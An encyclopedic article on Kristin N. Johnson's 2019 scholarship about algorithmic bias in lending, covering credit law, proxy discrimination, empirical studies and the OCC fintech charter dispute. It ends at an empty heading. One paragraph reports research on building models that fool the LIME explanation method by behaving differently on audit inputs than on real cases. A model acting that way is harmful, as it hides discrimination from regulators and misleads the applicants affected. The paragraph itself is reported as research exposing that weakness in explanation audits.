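# Kristin N. Johnson's scholarship on algorithmic bias and machine learning in finance

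## The 2019 writings and the lending law they address

Kristin N. Johnson is an American scholar of financial regulation. In 2019 she produced three pieces on algorithms that make decisions about people, especially about who may borrow: an essay with two co-authors, an article of her own, and written testimony for a committee of the US House of Representatives. These algorithms use machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program works out its own decision rules from past examples, such as records of which borrowers repaid a lender and which did not. In all three pieces, Johnson asks whether such programs will widen access to credit for people whom lenders have long turned away, or build old discrimination into new systems.

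The question was a practical one by then. Personal loans from online lenders in the United States grew from about $2.5 billion in 2013 to $17.7 billion in 2017, according to figures from the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, that Johnson and her co-authors quote. Many of these lenders were fintech firms, which in the essay means financial companies that take no deposits and build AI and predictive analytics into their business. (Others use "fintech" far more loosely, for anything from payment apps to virtual currencies.)

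### The texts and their author

*Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Bias in Finance* (Johnson, Pasquale and Chapman, 2019) is the fullest of the three writings on lending. Johnson, Pasquale and Chapman accept that learning algorithms might make up for decades of exclusion, but fear that fintech firms may instead "hardwire" into the market what they call predatory inclusion, giving an excluded group access to a product on terms that harm it. They want state and federal regulators to supervise the firms together, and to limit or in some instances ban the use of algorithms in consumer credit. They spend much of the essay arguing against a federal plan to let fintech firms operate as national banks. They wrote it for a symposium on AI, robotics and law at Fordham University on 15 February 2019, and the *Fordham Law Review* published it late that year.

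Johnson was then at Tulane University in New Orleans. Frank Pasquale was a law professor at the University of Maryland, and Jennifer Chapman was a research fellow there. Pasquale had argued in *The Black Box Society* (2015) that companies gather intimate data about people but keep secret the algorithms that turn the data into decisions.

In *Automating the Risk of Bias* (87 Geo. Wash. L. Rev. 1214), Johnson turns from regulators to companies. She examines automated decision-making (ADM) platforms, systems in which an algorithm makes or drives a decision such as granting a loan. She argues that corporate boards must oversee known risks, that bias in these platforms is such a risk, and that firms would reduce it by bringing more women into the development of the technology. The occasion helps explain her focus on boards and women, since the George Washington Law Review lists the article with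 the papers of a Fall 2018 symposium, most of which deal with women in boardrooms and corporate leadership.

Johnson gave the testimony on 25 July 2019, at a hearing on new kinds of data in credit scoring held by the House Financial Services Committee's task force on financial technology. In *The Future of Finance*, Johnson (2019) told the members that such data might help people with little or no credit history, but that the outcome would depend largely on how well regulators supervised the firms using it. She shared the panel with an official of the Government Accountability Office, an attorney from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a director of the research group Upturn, and the chief executive of the online lender Upstart. Her statement ranges more widely than the essay, into privacy and data theft. That week, Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus, had agreed to settle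 claims over a 2017 breach that exposed the records of more than 148 million Americans.

All three texts are legal arguments that rely on other people's data. The essay draws on a federal survey of households without bank accounts and a consumer group's 2004 count of errors in credit reports, and the testimony draws on a mortgage-pricing study by economists and lawyers at Berkeley. Johnson and her co-authors did no empirical research of their own, so their factual claims are only as strong as those sources.

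Before she became an academic, Johnson worked as an analyst at Goldman Sachs and then, after law school, as an associate at the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett and an in-house lawyer at JPMorgan. She moved from Seton Hall University to Tulane in 2018, according to Tulane Law School's *Prof. Kristin Johnson testifies before Congressional committee*, and later held a chair at Emory University in Atlanta. President Biden nominated her in 2021 to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets. She took office on 30 March 2022, according to her official CFTC biography, *Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson*. Her term ended in April 2025, but she stayed on, as commissioners may, and named 3 September 2025 as her last day in a statement printed by Markets Media (2025). She is now a professor at George Washington University, and her faculty profile, GW Law's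 *Kristin Johnson*, lists AI among her recent subjects. The 2019 texts predate her time as a regulator, and the CFTC has no authority over consumer loans.

### Credit scores and the people without one

A conventional American credit score is based on a person's credit bureau file. Banks, card issuers and other lenders report their customers' accounts to the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Each bureau records a person's past and present loans, credit limits, repayments and recent applications for credit, along with public records such as bankruptcies. A scoring model, most often one from the company FICO, calculates the score from this file. The House Financial Services Committee's *Examining the Use of Alternative Data in Underwriting and Credit Scoring* (2019), a staff memorandum for the hearing, lists the main factors as payment history, the share of available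 credit in use, the length of the credit history, and new accounts.

The score comes mostly from regression. The model's builders take a large set of old files, note which borrowers later fell behind, and give each factor the weight that best separates those borrowers from the rest. Applying the same weights to a new applicant's file produces that applicant's score. The method is old and fairly easy to inspect, since the factors are few and each has a known weight, but it cannot score an applicant whose file is empty.

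People with no history at the national credit bureaus are "credit invisible". Johnson calls those whose files are too thin or too old to score "unscorable". In her testimony, she said the first group included 26 million Americans and the second 19 million. The committee's memorandum gives the same numbers, citing a 2015 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending. It lists young Black and Hispanic adults in lower-income neighborhoods among the largest groups affected.

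Those estimates described December 2010, so they were more than eight years old when Johnson cited them. Kambara (2025) explains in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* that they were also wrong, because the CFPB's original sample lacked people whose files held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The 2015 report therefore counted these people as having no file. The correction cuts the number of credit invisible adults in 2010 to 13.5 million and raises the number with an unscored file to 29.7 million.

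| Share of US adults | December 2010, first estimate | December 2010, corrected | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Record too old to score | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Record too thin to score | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Scored | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

On either count, the two groups together made up a little under a fifth of adults in 2010, but their relative sizes changed. Most people without a score already have a file, but it doesn't have enough recent entries. By the end of 2020 the combined group had shrunk to about one adult in eight, or some 32 million people, of whom only 7 million were credit invisible. None of this was available to Johnson in 2019, but anyone who repeats her figures today greatly overstates the number of people with no file.

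The Fordham essay uses a different measure, the 33 million American households that in 2017 either had no bank account or had one but still used some financial services outside the banking system. This group overlaps with the population that has no credit score, but the two are not interchangeable.

The proposed remedy is alternative data, meaning information that the bureaus have not traditionally used in scoring. There is no settled list of what counts. The most conventional kind is a record of payments on bills that the bureaus have usually ignored, such as rent, electricity, phone and cable. A person who has never borrowed may still have paid rent on time for ten years, and those payments give a lender who can see them some evidence of whether the person pays their bills. Checking account records are a similar kind of data, showing income, spending and how often the balance runs low.

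Other kinds of data have less to do with paying bills. Some lenders consider education and occupation. Upstart did, and in 2017 it received the CFPB's first "no-action letter", an official statement that the agency did not expect to take enforcement action against it. Web browsing and search habits, location, and social media contacts are even less related to paying bills. Johnson groups these under behavioral scoring. The theory is that people resemble their friends and neighbors, so knowing who an applicant associates with can help predict the risk of default. She doubted that such data had a demonstrable link to financial responsibility.

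Lenders get some of this material from applicants and some from commercial data brokers. They also use web scraping, in which software copies information from web pages, including customers' online bank accounts, sometimes without their permission.

How much this data adds depends on the applicant. Johnson points out that heating bills in the northeast jump in winter and that families on fixed incomes may then pay late, so their utility records would count against them. People without a bank account have no transaction history for a lender to review. A neutral-looking item could also be so closely correlated with a trait such as race or sex that it acts as a proxy for it.

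### The two credit statutes

Two federal laws governed most of what Johnson was writing about. Congress passed both in the 1970s, with human loan officers and paper files in mind.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers the agencies that compile reports on consumers, the businesses that supply the data, and the lenders, employers and insurers who use those reports. Agencies must follow reasonable procedures to keep reports accurate and may release them only for purposes that the statute lists. Consumers can see their files and dispute mistakes. The Act defines "consumer report" broadly to include information from such an agency that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation or "mode of living", if someone will use it to decide on credit, insurance or a job.

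If a fintech firm's assessment of an applicant, built from browsing records or rent payments, counts as a consumer report, the firm that compiled it may owe all the duties of a credit bureau. Whether it counts depends largely on whether the firm supplies the assessment to others or only uses it for its own loans, because the Act is aimed at businesses that compile information for third parties. Johnson asked federal regulators to settle the question. The committee's staff also noted that data scraped from the web often comes with no procedure for correcting it.

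The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate in any part of a credit transaction because of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, because an applicant's income comes from public assistance, or because the applicant has exercised certain consumer rights. The CFPB fills in the details through Regulation B. Lawyers distinguish two ways of breaking such a law.

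Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. A lender commits it by quoting women a higher rate than men with the same finances, or by entering race into a scoring formula, even if the lender feels no hostility toward the group.

Disparate impact concerns rules that mention no protected trait. Suppose a bank makes no mortgage loans below $150,000. A challenger must first show that the rule shuts out a protected group more than others, for instance because Black applicants in the area tend to buy cheaper homes. The bank may then answer that the rule meets a real business need, because a small loan costs about as much to process as a large one and earns less. Even if the bank proves this, the challenger can win by showing that another policy, perhaps a modest fee on small loans, would meet the need with less harm to the group. The doctrine is especially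 important for decisions made by software because the challenger doesn't have to prove what the bank intended.

In 2019 it was already uncertain whether ECOA allowed disparate impact claims. Regulation B had referred to an "effects test", borrowed from employment law, since 1977. But in 2015 the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, relying partly on that statute's wording. The committee's memorandum describes the debate that followed over whether ECOA also allowed such claims.

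The CFPB has since removed the effects test from its rule. The new version, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026 and, according to KPMG's summary, adds that the Act does not recognize such a test. The ban on disparate treatment stays. NCLC objects that the agency has abandoned fifty years of consistent authority. In August the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, also gave up disparate impact cases, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The courts may still disagree with the agencies. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes a suit that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed on 29 October, the second against the rule. Johnson's 2019 texts assume a federal doctrine that the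 federal agencies no longer apply to credit other than home loans.

ECOA and FCRA both require a lender to give the customer an adverse action notice when it refuses an application or worsens the terms of an existing account. ECOA entitles the customer to the specific reasons, such as too short a credit history or too much debt for the income. If the lender relied on a consumer report, FCRA requires the notice to name the agency that supplied it and to remind the customer that they may obtain a copy and dispute errors. In January 2019, New York's financial regulator went further for life insurers. An insurer that uses outside data to turn someone down must disclose all the information behind the decision and the specific source of that information.

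The notice lets a rejected applicant correct a mistake or repair a weakness, and it lets one who suspects discrimination test the lender's stated reason. To state a reason, the lender has to know it. Johnson told the House task force that when a learning algorithm uses large volumes of alternative data, even its developers may be unable to explain a rejection.

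## How lending algorithms can discriminate and why their decisions are hard to explain

A learning algorithm can discriminate without being told to, because it takes its rules from past cases. Johnson and colleagues describe how developers usually divide those cases into three sets. The algorithm first searches a training set, perhaps tens of thousands of old loans marked as repaid or defaulted, for patterns that separate the two. Developers run the resulting rules on a validation set and adjust them. They then measure how often the finished rules predict correctly on a test set, which played no part in the earlier steps.

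A lending model can score well on its test set and still be unfair, because the test loans come from the same files as the training loans, and any unfairness that shaped one set also shaped the other. Suppose a lender used to push Black customers into expensive subprime loans. People default more often on expensive loans than they would on cheap ones. A model trained on that lender's files would reflect the higher default rate and mark similar customers as bad risks. Its predictions would look accurate on the test set because those loans would show the same pattern.

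In her testimony, Johnson described a program that Amazon built to score applicants for software jobs. Amazon gave it neutral instructions about skills and education and had it analyze the résumés of programmers the company had recently hired, most of whom were men. The program began to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of women's colleges. Johnson told the task force that the algorithm "went rogue", according to the House Financial Services Committee's transcript. That description is odd, since the program did roughly what its developers had asked, which was to find people like those Amazon already employed.

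Johnson and colleagues think that automated lending may only move discrimination from the bank manager's decisions to the programmer's choices or the training data. They accept its defenders' point that software feels no hostility toward anyone.

### Faulty and missing records

The data may also be wrong. The Fordham essay cites a consumer group's 2004 finding that 79 percent of credit reports had errors and 25 percent had errors serious enough to cause a denial of credit. The 79 percent figure is weak evidence about lending, because the essay's breakdown shows that 54 percent of the reports had inaccurate personal details, and an old address does not lower a credit score.

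The Federal Trade Commission's 2012 study is a better guide. In it, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports from the three national bureaus with expert help and disputed apparent errors. About a fifth of them got a bureau to change a report, 13 percent saw a score change, and about 5 percent moved into a better risk category. That 5 percent is far below four reports in five, but it would still mean about ten million of the nearly 200 million people with scores.

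Gaps in the data cause a different problem, because developers have to decide how to handle them. Johnson points out that developers clean, sample and rescale the data and choose which features to keep, and that each step involves judgment. They commonly drop everyone whose record has a missing value. In lending, that could remove many of the people with limited credit histories whom alternative data is supposed to help.

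In a 2021 paper on US mortgages, the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that credit scores predicted default less precisely for historically underserved groups. This was mainly because these groups' credit files held less information, not because the scoring formula fitted them badly. Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half of the disparity in approval rates. Their findings support Johnson's worry about incomplete data, but they are also the fintech firms' best argument for collecting more data.

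### Proxies, with a worked example

A lending algorithm can discriminate even when race and sex are deleted from its data. It uses whatever variables sort applicants most efficiently, and a proxy for race can have much the same effect as race itself.

In American lending, the classic proxy for race is the neighborhood. Lenders once used maps that marked Black districts as bad risks, a practice known as redlining. Johnson and colleagues compare this to Amazon's same-day Prime delivery, which Bloomberg journalists found in 2016 left out predominantly Black ZIP codes. The comparison is loose, since delivery is not credit and the essay offers no evidence that a learning algorithm drew the delivery map. Still, a company can evidently produce a map that divides neighborhoods by race without using race as an input.

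An illustration with invented numbers makes the mechanism clearer. A lender's model approves only applicants with feature X, say five years with the same employer. Of 1,000 applicants in group A, 700 have the feature, and of 1,000 in group B, 400 do. The lender approves 70 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, a ratio of 0.57, although group membership was never an input. (US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Credit law has no fixed threshold.)

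A low ratio does not by itself prove that the lender broke the law. Under the disparate impact test, which federal agencies no longer apply to most credit, the challenger would first present the 0.57 ratio and identify X as its cause. The lender would then try to justify using X. It has a serious business reason if 4 percent of borrowers with X default compared with 12 percent of those without it, but no such reason if the two rates are about the same.

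Suppose the challenger finds another feature, Y, such as two years of rent paid on time, which 65 percent of group A and 55 percent of group B have. The ratio rises to 0.85. If Y predicts default as well as X does, the lender should have used Y, and the challenger wins. If Y is slightly less accurate, the parties will argue over how much accuracy the lender must give up.

Real models are harder to challenge because the discrimination may not come from any single variable. A model with hundreds of variables can combine shopping habits, phone type and time of day into something that works like an address. Aaron Rieke of the research group Upturn warned the House Financial Services Committee's task force that thousands of behavioral data points could act "just like a ZIP Code". Removing one data point may change little, since the model can reconstruct most of its information from the others.

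In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the Era of FinTech*, a Berkeley mortgage study that Johnson cites, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2018) propose a test for whether lenders should be allowed to use a variable that correlates with ethnicity. Their example is an applicant's high school. It probably predicts repayment because it hints at family wealth, which lenders often cannot see. They would allow lenders to use it if wealth fully explains its correlation with ethnicity, but not if it still correlates with ethnicity among people of equal wealth. This test is stricter than the defense lenders prefer, that any variable correlated with default is acceptable. It is difficult to apply because it requires data on wealth, a burden that Bartlett and colleagues would put on the lenders.

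### When the lender wants profit

The model described so far predicts default, but a lender may care more about profit, and a riskier borrower can be more profitable. In a footnote to the Fordham essay, Johnson and colleagues observe that customers who pay late may be much more profitable than good credit risks because they pay more in interest and fees.

The footnote deserves more room than the essay gives it. A model trained to find profitable customers might select people who will struggle with a loan but keep paying. The essay quotes an example of such a loan, with a $30 fee on $200 borrowed for two weeks, or almost 400 percent a year. If the model brought in more borrowers from group B, the approval ratio in the illustration would improve, and the lender would look fairer by that measure while practicing predatory inclusion.

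The essay names no US lender whose learning model has done this. It relies on the record of older lenders and on reports from Kenya, where digital lenders sent text message advertisements to people already in debt and hounded those who fell behind. Expensive credit is not always harmful. The essay quotes a Federal Reserve Board working paper by Christine Dobridge, who found that access to payday loans helped households keep up spending on food and mortgages after hurricanes and blizzards, but reduced their well-being in an average period.

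Bartlett and colleagues summarize a British study in which Will Dobbie and co-authors found that a high-cost lender was biased against immigrant and older applicants when measured by long-run profits, but not by the short-run measure the firm used to judge its loan examiners. A model aimed at long-run profit would presumably have lent to more immigrants. Whether those loans would have helped them depends on what the loans cost, which approval figures don't show.

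### Fintech lenders compared with loan officers

For evidence that algorithms repeat old biases, Johnson relies on a single study. Her testimony reports that fintech and traditional mortgage lenders both discriminate against Latino and Black borrowers, and a footnote gives the extra cost as 7.9 basis points on home purchases and 3.6 on refinancing. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.)

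The study's method relies on how Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee most standard US mortgages, price default risk. They charge the lender according to a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. The guarantee removes the lender's own credit risk, and two borrowers in the same cell of the grid should cost the lender the same to insure. If one ethnic group still pays more than another within a cell, credit risk cannot be the reason.

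The testimony dates the study to October 2018, but the draft from that month has different figures. Bartlett and colleagues put the gap there at 5.6 to 8.6 basis points on purchases and 1 to 3 on refinancing. With their strictest controls, fintech lenders charged minority borrowers 5.3 basis points more, compared with 5.6 for all lenders. On a $175,000 mortgage, 5.3 basis points is about $93 a year. Bartlett and colleagues suspected that fintech and other lenders were both seeking profit by charging more to people who were less likely to shop around.

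The testimony omits the same draft's finding that face-to-face lenders rejected Latino and Black applicants 4 percent more often, while fintech lenders did not discriminate in rejections. This finding is less certain than the one on prices because the researchers had no credit scores for rejected applicants and used neighborhood figures instead. Johnson's numbers match a version that the National Bureau of Economic Research circulated in June 2019, whose abstract also reports that fintech algorithms discriminated 40 percent less than face-to-face lenders.

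In the more cautious published version, *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Bartlett, Morse and colleagues found similar gaps at fintech and other lenders on the Fannie and Freddie loans. On mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the fintech gap was smaller for loans made in 2009–2015 and for refinancing in 2018–2019. They put the total cost to minority borrowers at over $450 million a year. The gap itself is in dispute, since Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo reported in 2021 that on FHA loans, differences in the upfront fees that borrowers pay to lower their rate offset the differences in rates.

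Johnson was right that automation had not removed the price gap. But her testimony could easily have led a member of Congress to think that fintech lenders were worse than loan officers, which none of these versions suggests.

The study also compares types of lender, some of which may use quite simple software, so it provides little evidence about machine learning itself. Andreas Fuster and three co-authors tested the effect of machine learning directly in a 2022 *Journal of Finance* paper. They predicted default on US mortgages with a standard regression and with a machine learning model, giving neither the borrower's race. The machine learning model was more accurate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the change. Most of this disparity came from the newer model's greater flexibility in using ordinary variables such as income and credit score,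 and little of it from proxies for race. If that holds for other kinds of credit, looking for proxies will miss much of the disparity.

### Upstart's results and the kinds of alternative data

Dave Girouard, chief executive of the online lender Upstart, made the opposing case at the 2019 hearing. Upstart's model used education, work history and details such as the size of the loan requested. Girouard told the House Financial Services Committee's task force that the model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional one, at interest rates 3.57 percentage points lower. For people with FICO scores between 620 and 660, just below prime, he said approvals rose 95 percent. He also said that every traditionally underserved group did better and that quarterly tests reported to the CFPB had found no unlawful bias.

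Girouard had said that FICO scores and income were "terribly biased", so adding other data reduced the bias. Patrick McHenry, the committee's senior Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel disagreed. Johnson did not, but began to say that the underlying data were biased too, giving the example of arrest records from neighborhoods that the police patrol heavily. McHenry cut her off, saying that this was "the Financial Services Committee and not the Judiciary Committee".

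Both of them had a point. A new model can improve on FICO without being free of bias, but Upstart's figures could not show that the gap between groups had narrowed. If both approval rates in the earlier illustration rise by 27 percent, they become 89 and 51 percent. Both groups gain, but the ratio is still 0.57. The comparison was also limited to Upstart's own model and applicants. Girouard explained under questioning that the company had compared the model's results with and without the alternative data. A rival lender's model might have been a tougher benchmark.

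In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes from Upstart for applicants who were identical except for their college. A graduate of Howard University, which is historically Black, would have paid about $3,500 more over a five-year loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the criticism, but later that year it agreed to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its lending. The firm found that Upstart approved Black applicants at a substantially lower rate than white applicants, and that an alternative model could reduce the difference. When the monitoring ended in 2024, the two sides had still not agreed on how much accuracy Upstart should give up to reduce the difference, which is the same dispute as the one over feature Y.

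Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center had raised the problem with education at the hearing. She told the House Financial Services Committee's task force that more than 36 percent of non-Hispanic white Americans had a college degree, compared with 23 percent of African Americans and under 16 percent of Hispanics.

*Testimony of Aaron Rieke* (Rieke, 2019) offers a more useful way to sort the data. Rieke calls payment and bank records "conventional" and everything further removed from a person's finances "fringe". Fringe data may still predict default. iPhone owners default less than Android owners, but mostly because they are richer, and the type of phone would not show a lender that someone with a cheap one pays carefully. Rieke thought conventional data promising and the evidence on fringe data equivocal. He also suspected that American lenders used less fringe data than the publicity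 suggested. Education doesn't fit neatly into either category, since it is related to earnings but doesn't show whether someone pays their bills.

### The duty to give reasons

With a conventional score, a lender can explain a refusal by listing the factors that lowered the applicant's score the most. A complex model may have no such list. A short job history might count against an applicant only in combination with a recent move and a large loan request, so it is unclear which of the three is the reason. Even a full account of such a model could be useless. Johnson and colleagues compare it to a map of every synapse that fires while a manager decides on a vacation request.

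ECOA and Regulation B require US lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when an algorithm's decisions are hard to explain. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular stating that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so means it cannot give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on the agency's sample form when the real reason was something else. An agency can withdraw guidance like this when its leadership changes, but the duty to give specific reasons would remain in force without the circulars.

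The essay calls for explainable AI, meaning models whose decisions people can understand, and gives three arguments for it. First, nobody should act on a prediction or use a model on blind faith. Second, explanations expose hidden flaws. Third, developers who understand a model can correct it, and experts can judge whether the relationships it has found make sense.

Trust is the weakest of these as an argument about bias, because people can trust an unfair model. The other two depend on the explanation being true, but it is often an approximation. The essay draws heavily on a 2016 paper by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, which introduced a popular method called LIME. LIME repeatedly makes small changes to an applicant's details and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a short list of weights that approximates the model's behavior for similar applicants.

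In 2020 Singh and four other researchers showed how to fool LIME. They built models that decided real cases by race or sex but used harmless features on the artificial cases LIME generates, so LIME's explanations pointed to those features. A lender would have to set this up deliberately, but a regulator who accepts a lender's explanations without access to the model is relying heavily on the lender's honesty.

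An accurate explanation does not necessarily remove the bias. In the worked example, the lender can truthfully tell every rejected applicant that they have not spent five years with one employer, and still approve the two groups at 70 and 40 percent. No single notice reveals the pattern, so someone has to compare outcomes across groups, as Girouard recommended at the hearing. That is difficult outside mortgages. As Rieke noted, most other lenders do not collect data on their borrowers' race, so a lender checking its own model usually has to guess it, typically from surnames and addresses.

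## The regulatory gap and the proposed limits on algorithms

Comparing outcomes across groups is easier with the power to demand a lender's records, and in the United States, who has that power depends largely on the lender's license. Under the dual banking system, banks choose between a state charter and a national one. State regulators supervise state-chartered banks from day to day, but those banks must also follow federal rules. National banks answer mainly to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, and are exempt from many state rules because federal law overrides them, which is called preemption. A lender that takes no deposits usually has no bank charter, so it needs a license from each state that requires one and must follow that state's lending rules.

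On 31 July 2018 the OCC (2018) gave these lenders another option by announcing that fintech firms that do not take deposits could apply for a special purpose national bank charter. The agency relied on a regulation it had amended in 2003, under which such a bank need only do one of three things: take deposits, pay checks or lend money. On this reading, a company that only lends can be a national bank. The National Bank Act dates from 1864, but the OCC had never expressly claimed the power to charter banks that do not take deposits until 2003.

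### What the charter offered a lender

Johnson and colleagues thought that fintech firms would use the charter for regulatory arbitrage, choosing a legal form to get the weaker regulator. Their best example is interest rates. Federal law lets a national bank charge the rates allowed in the state where it is located, even to borrowers in other states. New York makes it a crime to charge most borrowers more than 25 percent a year. A lender with a fintech charter and an office in a state without a cap could offer New Yorkers the two-week loan at almost 400 percent that the essay describes. Johnson and colleagues quote a coalition of 270 community, labor and other groups, which said that in 2017 more than 90 million Americans lived in places where payday lending was illegal.

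The state would lose income as well. New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) pays its operating expenses from assessments on the institutions it licenses, and a firm that switched to a national charter would stop contributing. The department would then have less money to enforce consumer protection and antidiscrimination law against other firms. This argument is plausible, but the essay has no estimate of how many firms would switch or how much they paid.

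The argument about deposit insurance is weaker, at least for lenders. A firm without deposits cannot get federal deposit insurance, so the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation would presumably not supervise it. Johnson and colleagues add that it might escape state requirements to post a bond and hold enough capital and cash. Those rules matter a great deal to customers when a payment company fails while holding their money, but a borrower whose lender fails has no savings at stake and still owes the debt.

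The Community Reinvestment Act (CRA), which presses insured banks to serve the lower-income neighborhoods where they do business, would not cover a bank without deposits. The OCC promised to ask for a similar commitment, but the essay quotes the banking commentator Kenneth Thomas, who expected "CRA-lite" at best and a full exemption at worst. Johnson and colleagues add that if the OCC did enforce serious duties, fintech firms would probably avoid the charter.

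Johnson and colleagues overstate the regulatory gap on discrimination when they argue that a charter might reduce a firm's exposure to state antidiscrimination law. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the National Bank Act has overridden a state consumer finance law only in limited cases, chiefly when the law "prevents or significantly interferes" with a national bank's powers. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), the Supreme Court had already allowed states to sue national banks under state fair lending laws, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. The OCC wrote in 2016 that state laws on fair lending, discrimination and debt collection would generally apply to fintech firms with the new charter.

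The states would lose routine inspection. *Cuomo* did not let them demand a national bank's records as its supervisor would, so a state attorney general would have to go to court. That is a serious handicap with a learning algorithm, because no single rejection reveals the pattern. A state that has to sue before it can see the model may never find out that it has a case. Johnson and colleagues make a related point when they object that the charter would impede regulators who want more transparency.

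They also thought the OCC was repeating an old mistake. Before the 2008 financial crisis, federal agencies overrode state consumer protection laws, citing inclusion and innovation. The official inquiry into the crisis found that this left the OCC and the Office of Thrift Supervision as the only regulators able to prohibit abusive lending by national banks, federal savings institutions and their direct subsidiaries. Johnson and colleagues say federal authorities lacked the staff to do it. They draw a second parallel with derivatives. From the 1980s until 2008, the OCC let banks trade derivatives ever more freely, partly on the theory that this would help banks manage risk.

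The mortgage comparison is closer, but it explains only part of what went wrong. State-licensed independent mortgage companies made a large share of the subprime loans, so leaving fintech regulation to the states would not by itself have prevented the same problems from recurring.

### The OCC's case

The OCC argued that fintech firms and their customers would benefit from one set of rules and one experienced supervisor. In its *Policy Statement on Financial Technology Companies' Eligibility to Apply for National Bank Charters* (2018), the OCC said it would supervise the firms like comparable national banks, with requirements for capital, liquidity and risk management. Each firm would need a plan for severe financial trouble and a commitment to financial inclusion suited to its business. Supporters of national charters for fintech firms also feared that states would loosen their rules to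 attract these firms.

Johnson and colleagues call the arguments for exclusive federal control "weak, inaccurate, and, in some instances, simply wrong". But they say little about what it costs a small lender to follow fifty sets of rules, which was the OCC's best argument.

The essay rightly warns that payday lenders could presumably apply for the charter, but it also omits the OCC's written promise to turn down proposals whose products had "predatory, unfair, or deceptive features". The promise was fairly weak, since the policy set no maximum interest rate and did not define "predatory". Officials might disagree about whether a loan at 60 percent was predatory or a fair price for a risky borrower. A later Comptroller could also have changed the policy without asking Congress.

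### The lawsuit and the unused charter

New York's DFS first sued in May 2017, but a federal judge dismissed the case as premature because the OCC had not yet made its final decision. The department sued again in September 2018. In the *Decision and Order* (Marrero, 2019), issued on 2 May, Judge Victor Marrero let the main claims go ahead and dismissed only a claim under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states. He held that the "business of banking" in the National Bank Act unambiguously includes taking deposits. Both sides accepted that this ruling decided the case in the district court, which then set aside the OCC's decision nationwide for all fintech firms that do not take deposits. Johnson and colleagues were therefore writing while New York was winning the case.

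New York lost on appeal in *Lacewell v. Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2021). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled that the department had no standing to sue because it had not been harmed and was not about to be. No fintech firm without deposits had formally applied for a charter, so no charter had displaced New York law. The court did not decide whether a bank must take deposits. The law firm Jones Day warned in *OCC Victory in Second Circuit Not a Clear Victory for Fintech Charters* (2021) that any charter the OCC granted would probably bring another lawsuit. The OCC would have a harder time in that lawsuit today because it had relied on a doctrine, abandoned by the Supreme Court in 2024, under which courts deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous phrase.

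No firm appears to have received the charter. The appeals court noted in June 2021 that the OCC had not yet used the 2003 rule to grant one to any institution without deposits, and in early 2026 Banking Dive called the effort "unsuccessful". The closest test came from Figure Technologies, which applied in 2020 for a national charter without deposit insurance. The state bank supervisors' association also sued over that application, but dropped the case in 2022 after Figure changed it to include insurance.

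The essay's prediction about the charter is therefore untested. Nobody can tell from these events whether the OCC would have kept its promise about predatory loans, or whether many fintech firms would have left the state system. The lack of applicants doesn't show that the charter was unattractive, since its legality was in doubt almost from the start.

Lenders found other ways around state interest caps. Dhaliwal and Madia (2024) describe one in *Massachusetts AG Forces Fintech From State as Part of True Lender Settlement*. A California fintech firm made small loans in Massachusetts through a bank in Utah, at annual rates that the Massachusetts attorney general said routinely exceeded 100 percent. The attorney general argued that the firm was the "true lender" and had to obey the state's cap. The firm agreed to pay $625,000 in restitution and stop doing business in Massachusetts. If the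 firm had held its own national charter and been located in Utah, this argument would have failed, because the true lender would have been a national bank. The case supports the essay's reasoning about interest rates, although the firm's partnership with the Utah bank needed no new charter.

A fintech lender can also gain a bank's legal advantages by buying one. In 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen urged regulators to stop the online lender Enova from buying the digital bank Grasshopper, citing what they called Enova's "history of predatory lending", as Banking Dive reported. Johnson and colleagues had listed CashNetUSA, an Enova brand, among the fintech firms offering payday-style loans. Because Grasshopper is a national bank, the purchase would give Enova deposit insurance and the freedom over interest rates that worried Johnson and her colleagues.

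Fintech firms are now also applying for conventional charters. The OCC (2026) counted 40 applications for new charters in the 18 months to August. Most of the 18 it received in 2025 were for trust banks, which may hold customers' assets but may not lend. Mercury, a fintech firm that serves businesses, is an exception. It won conditional approval for a bank in April 2026 and plans to expand its lending to businesses and individuals, according to National Mortgage News' *Fintechs asking for, and receiving, bank charters in 2026*.

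### The remedies

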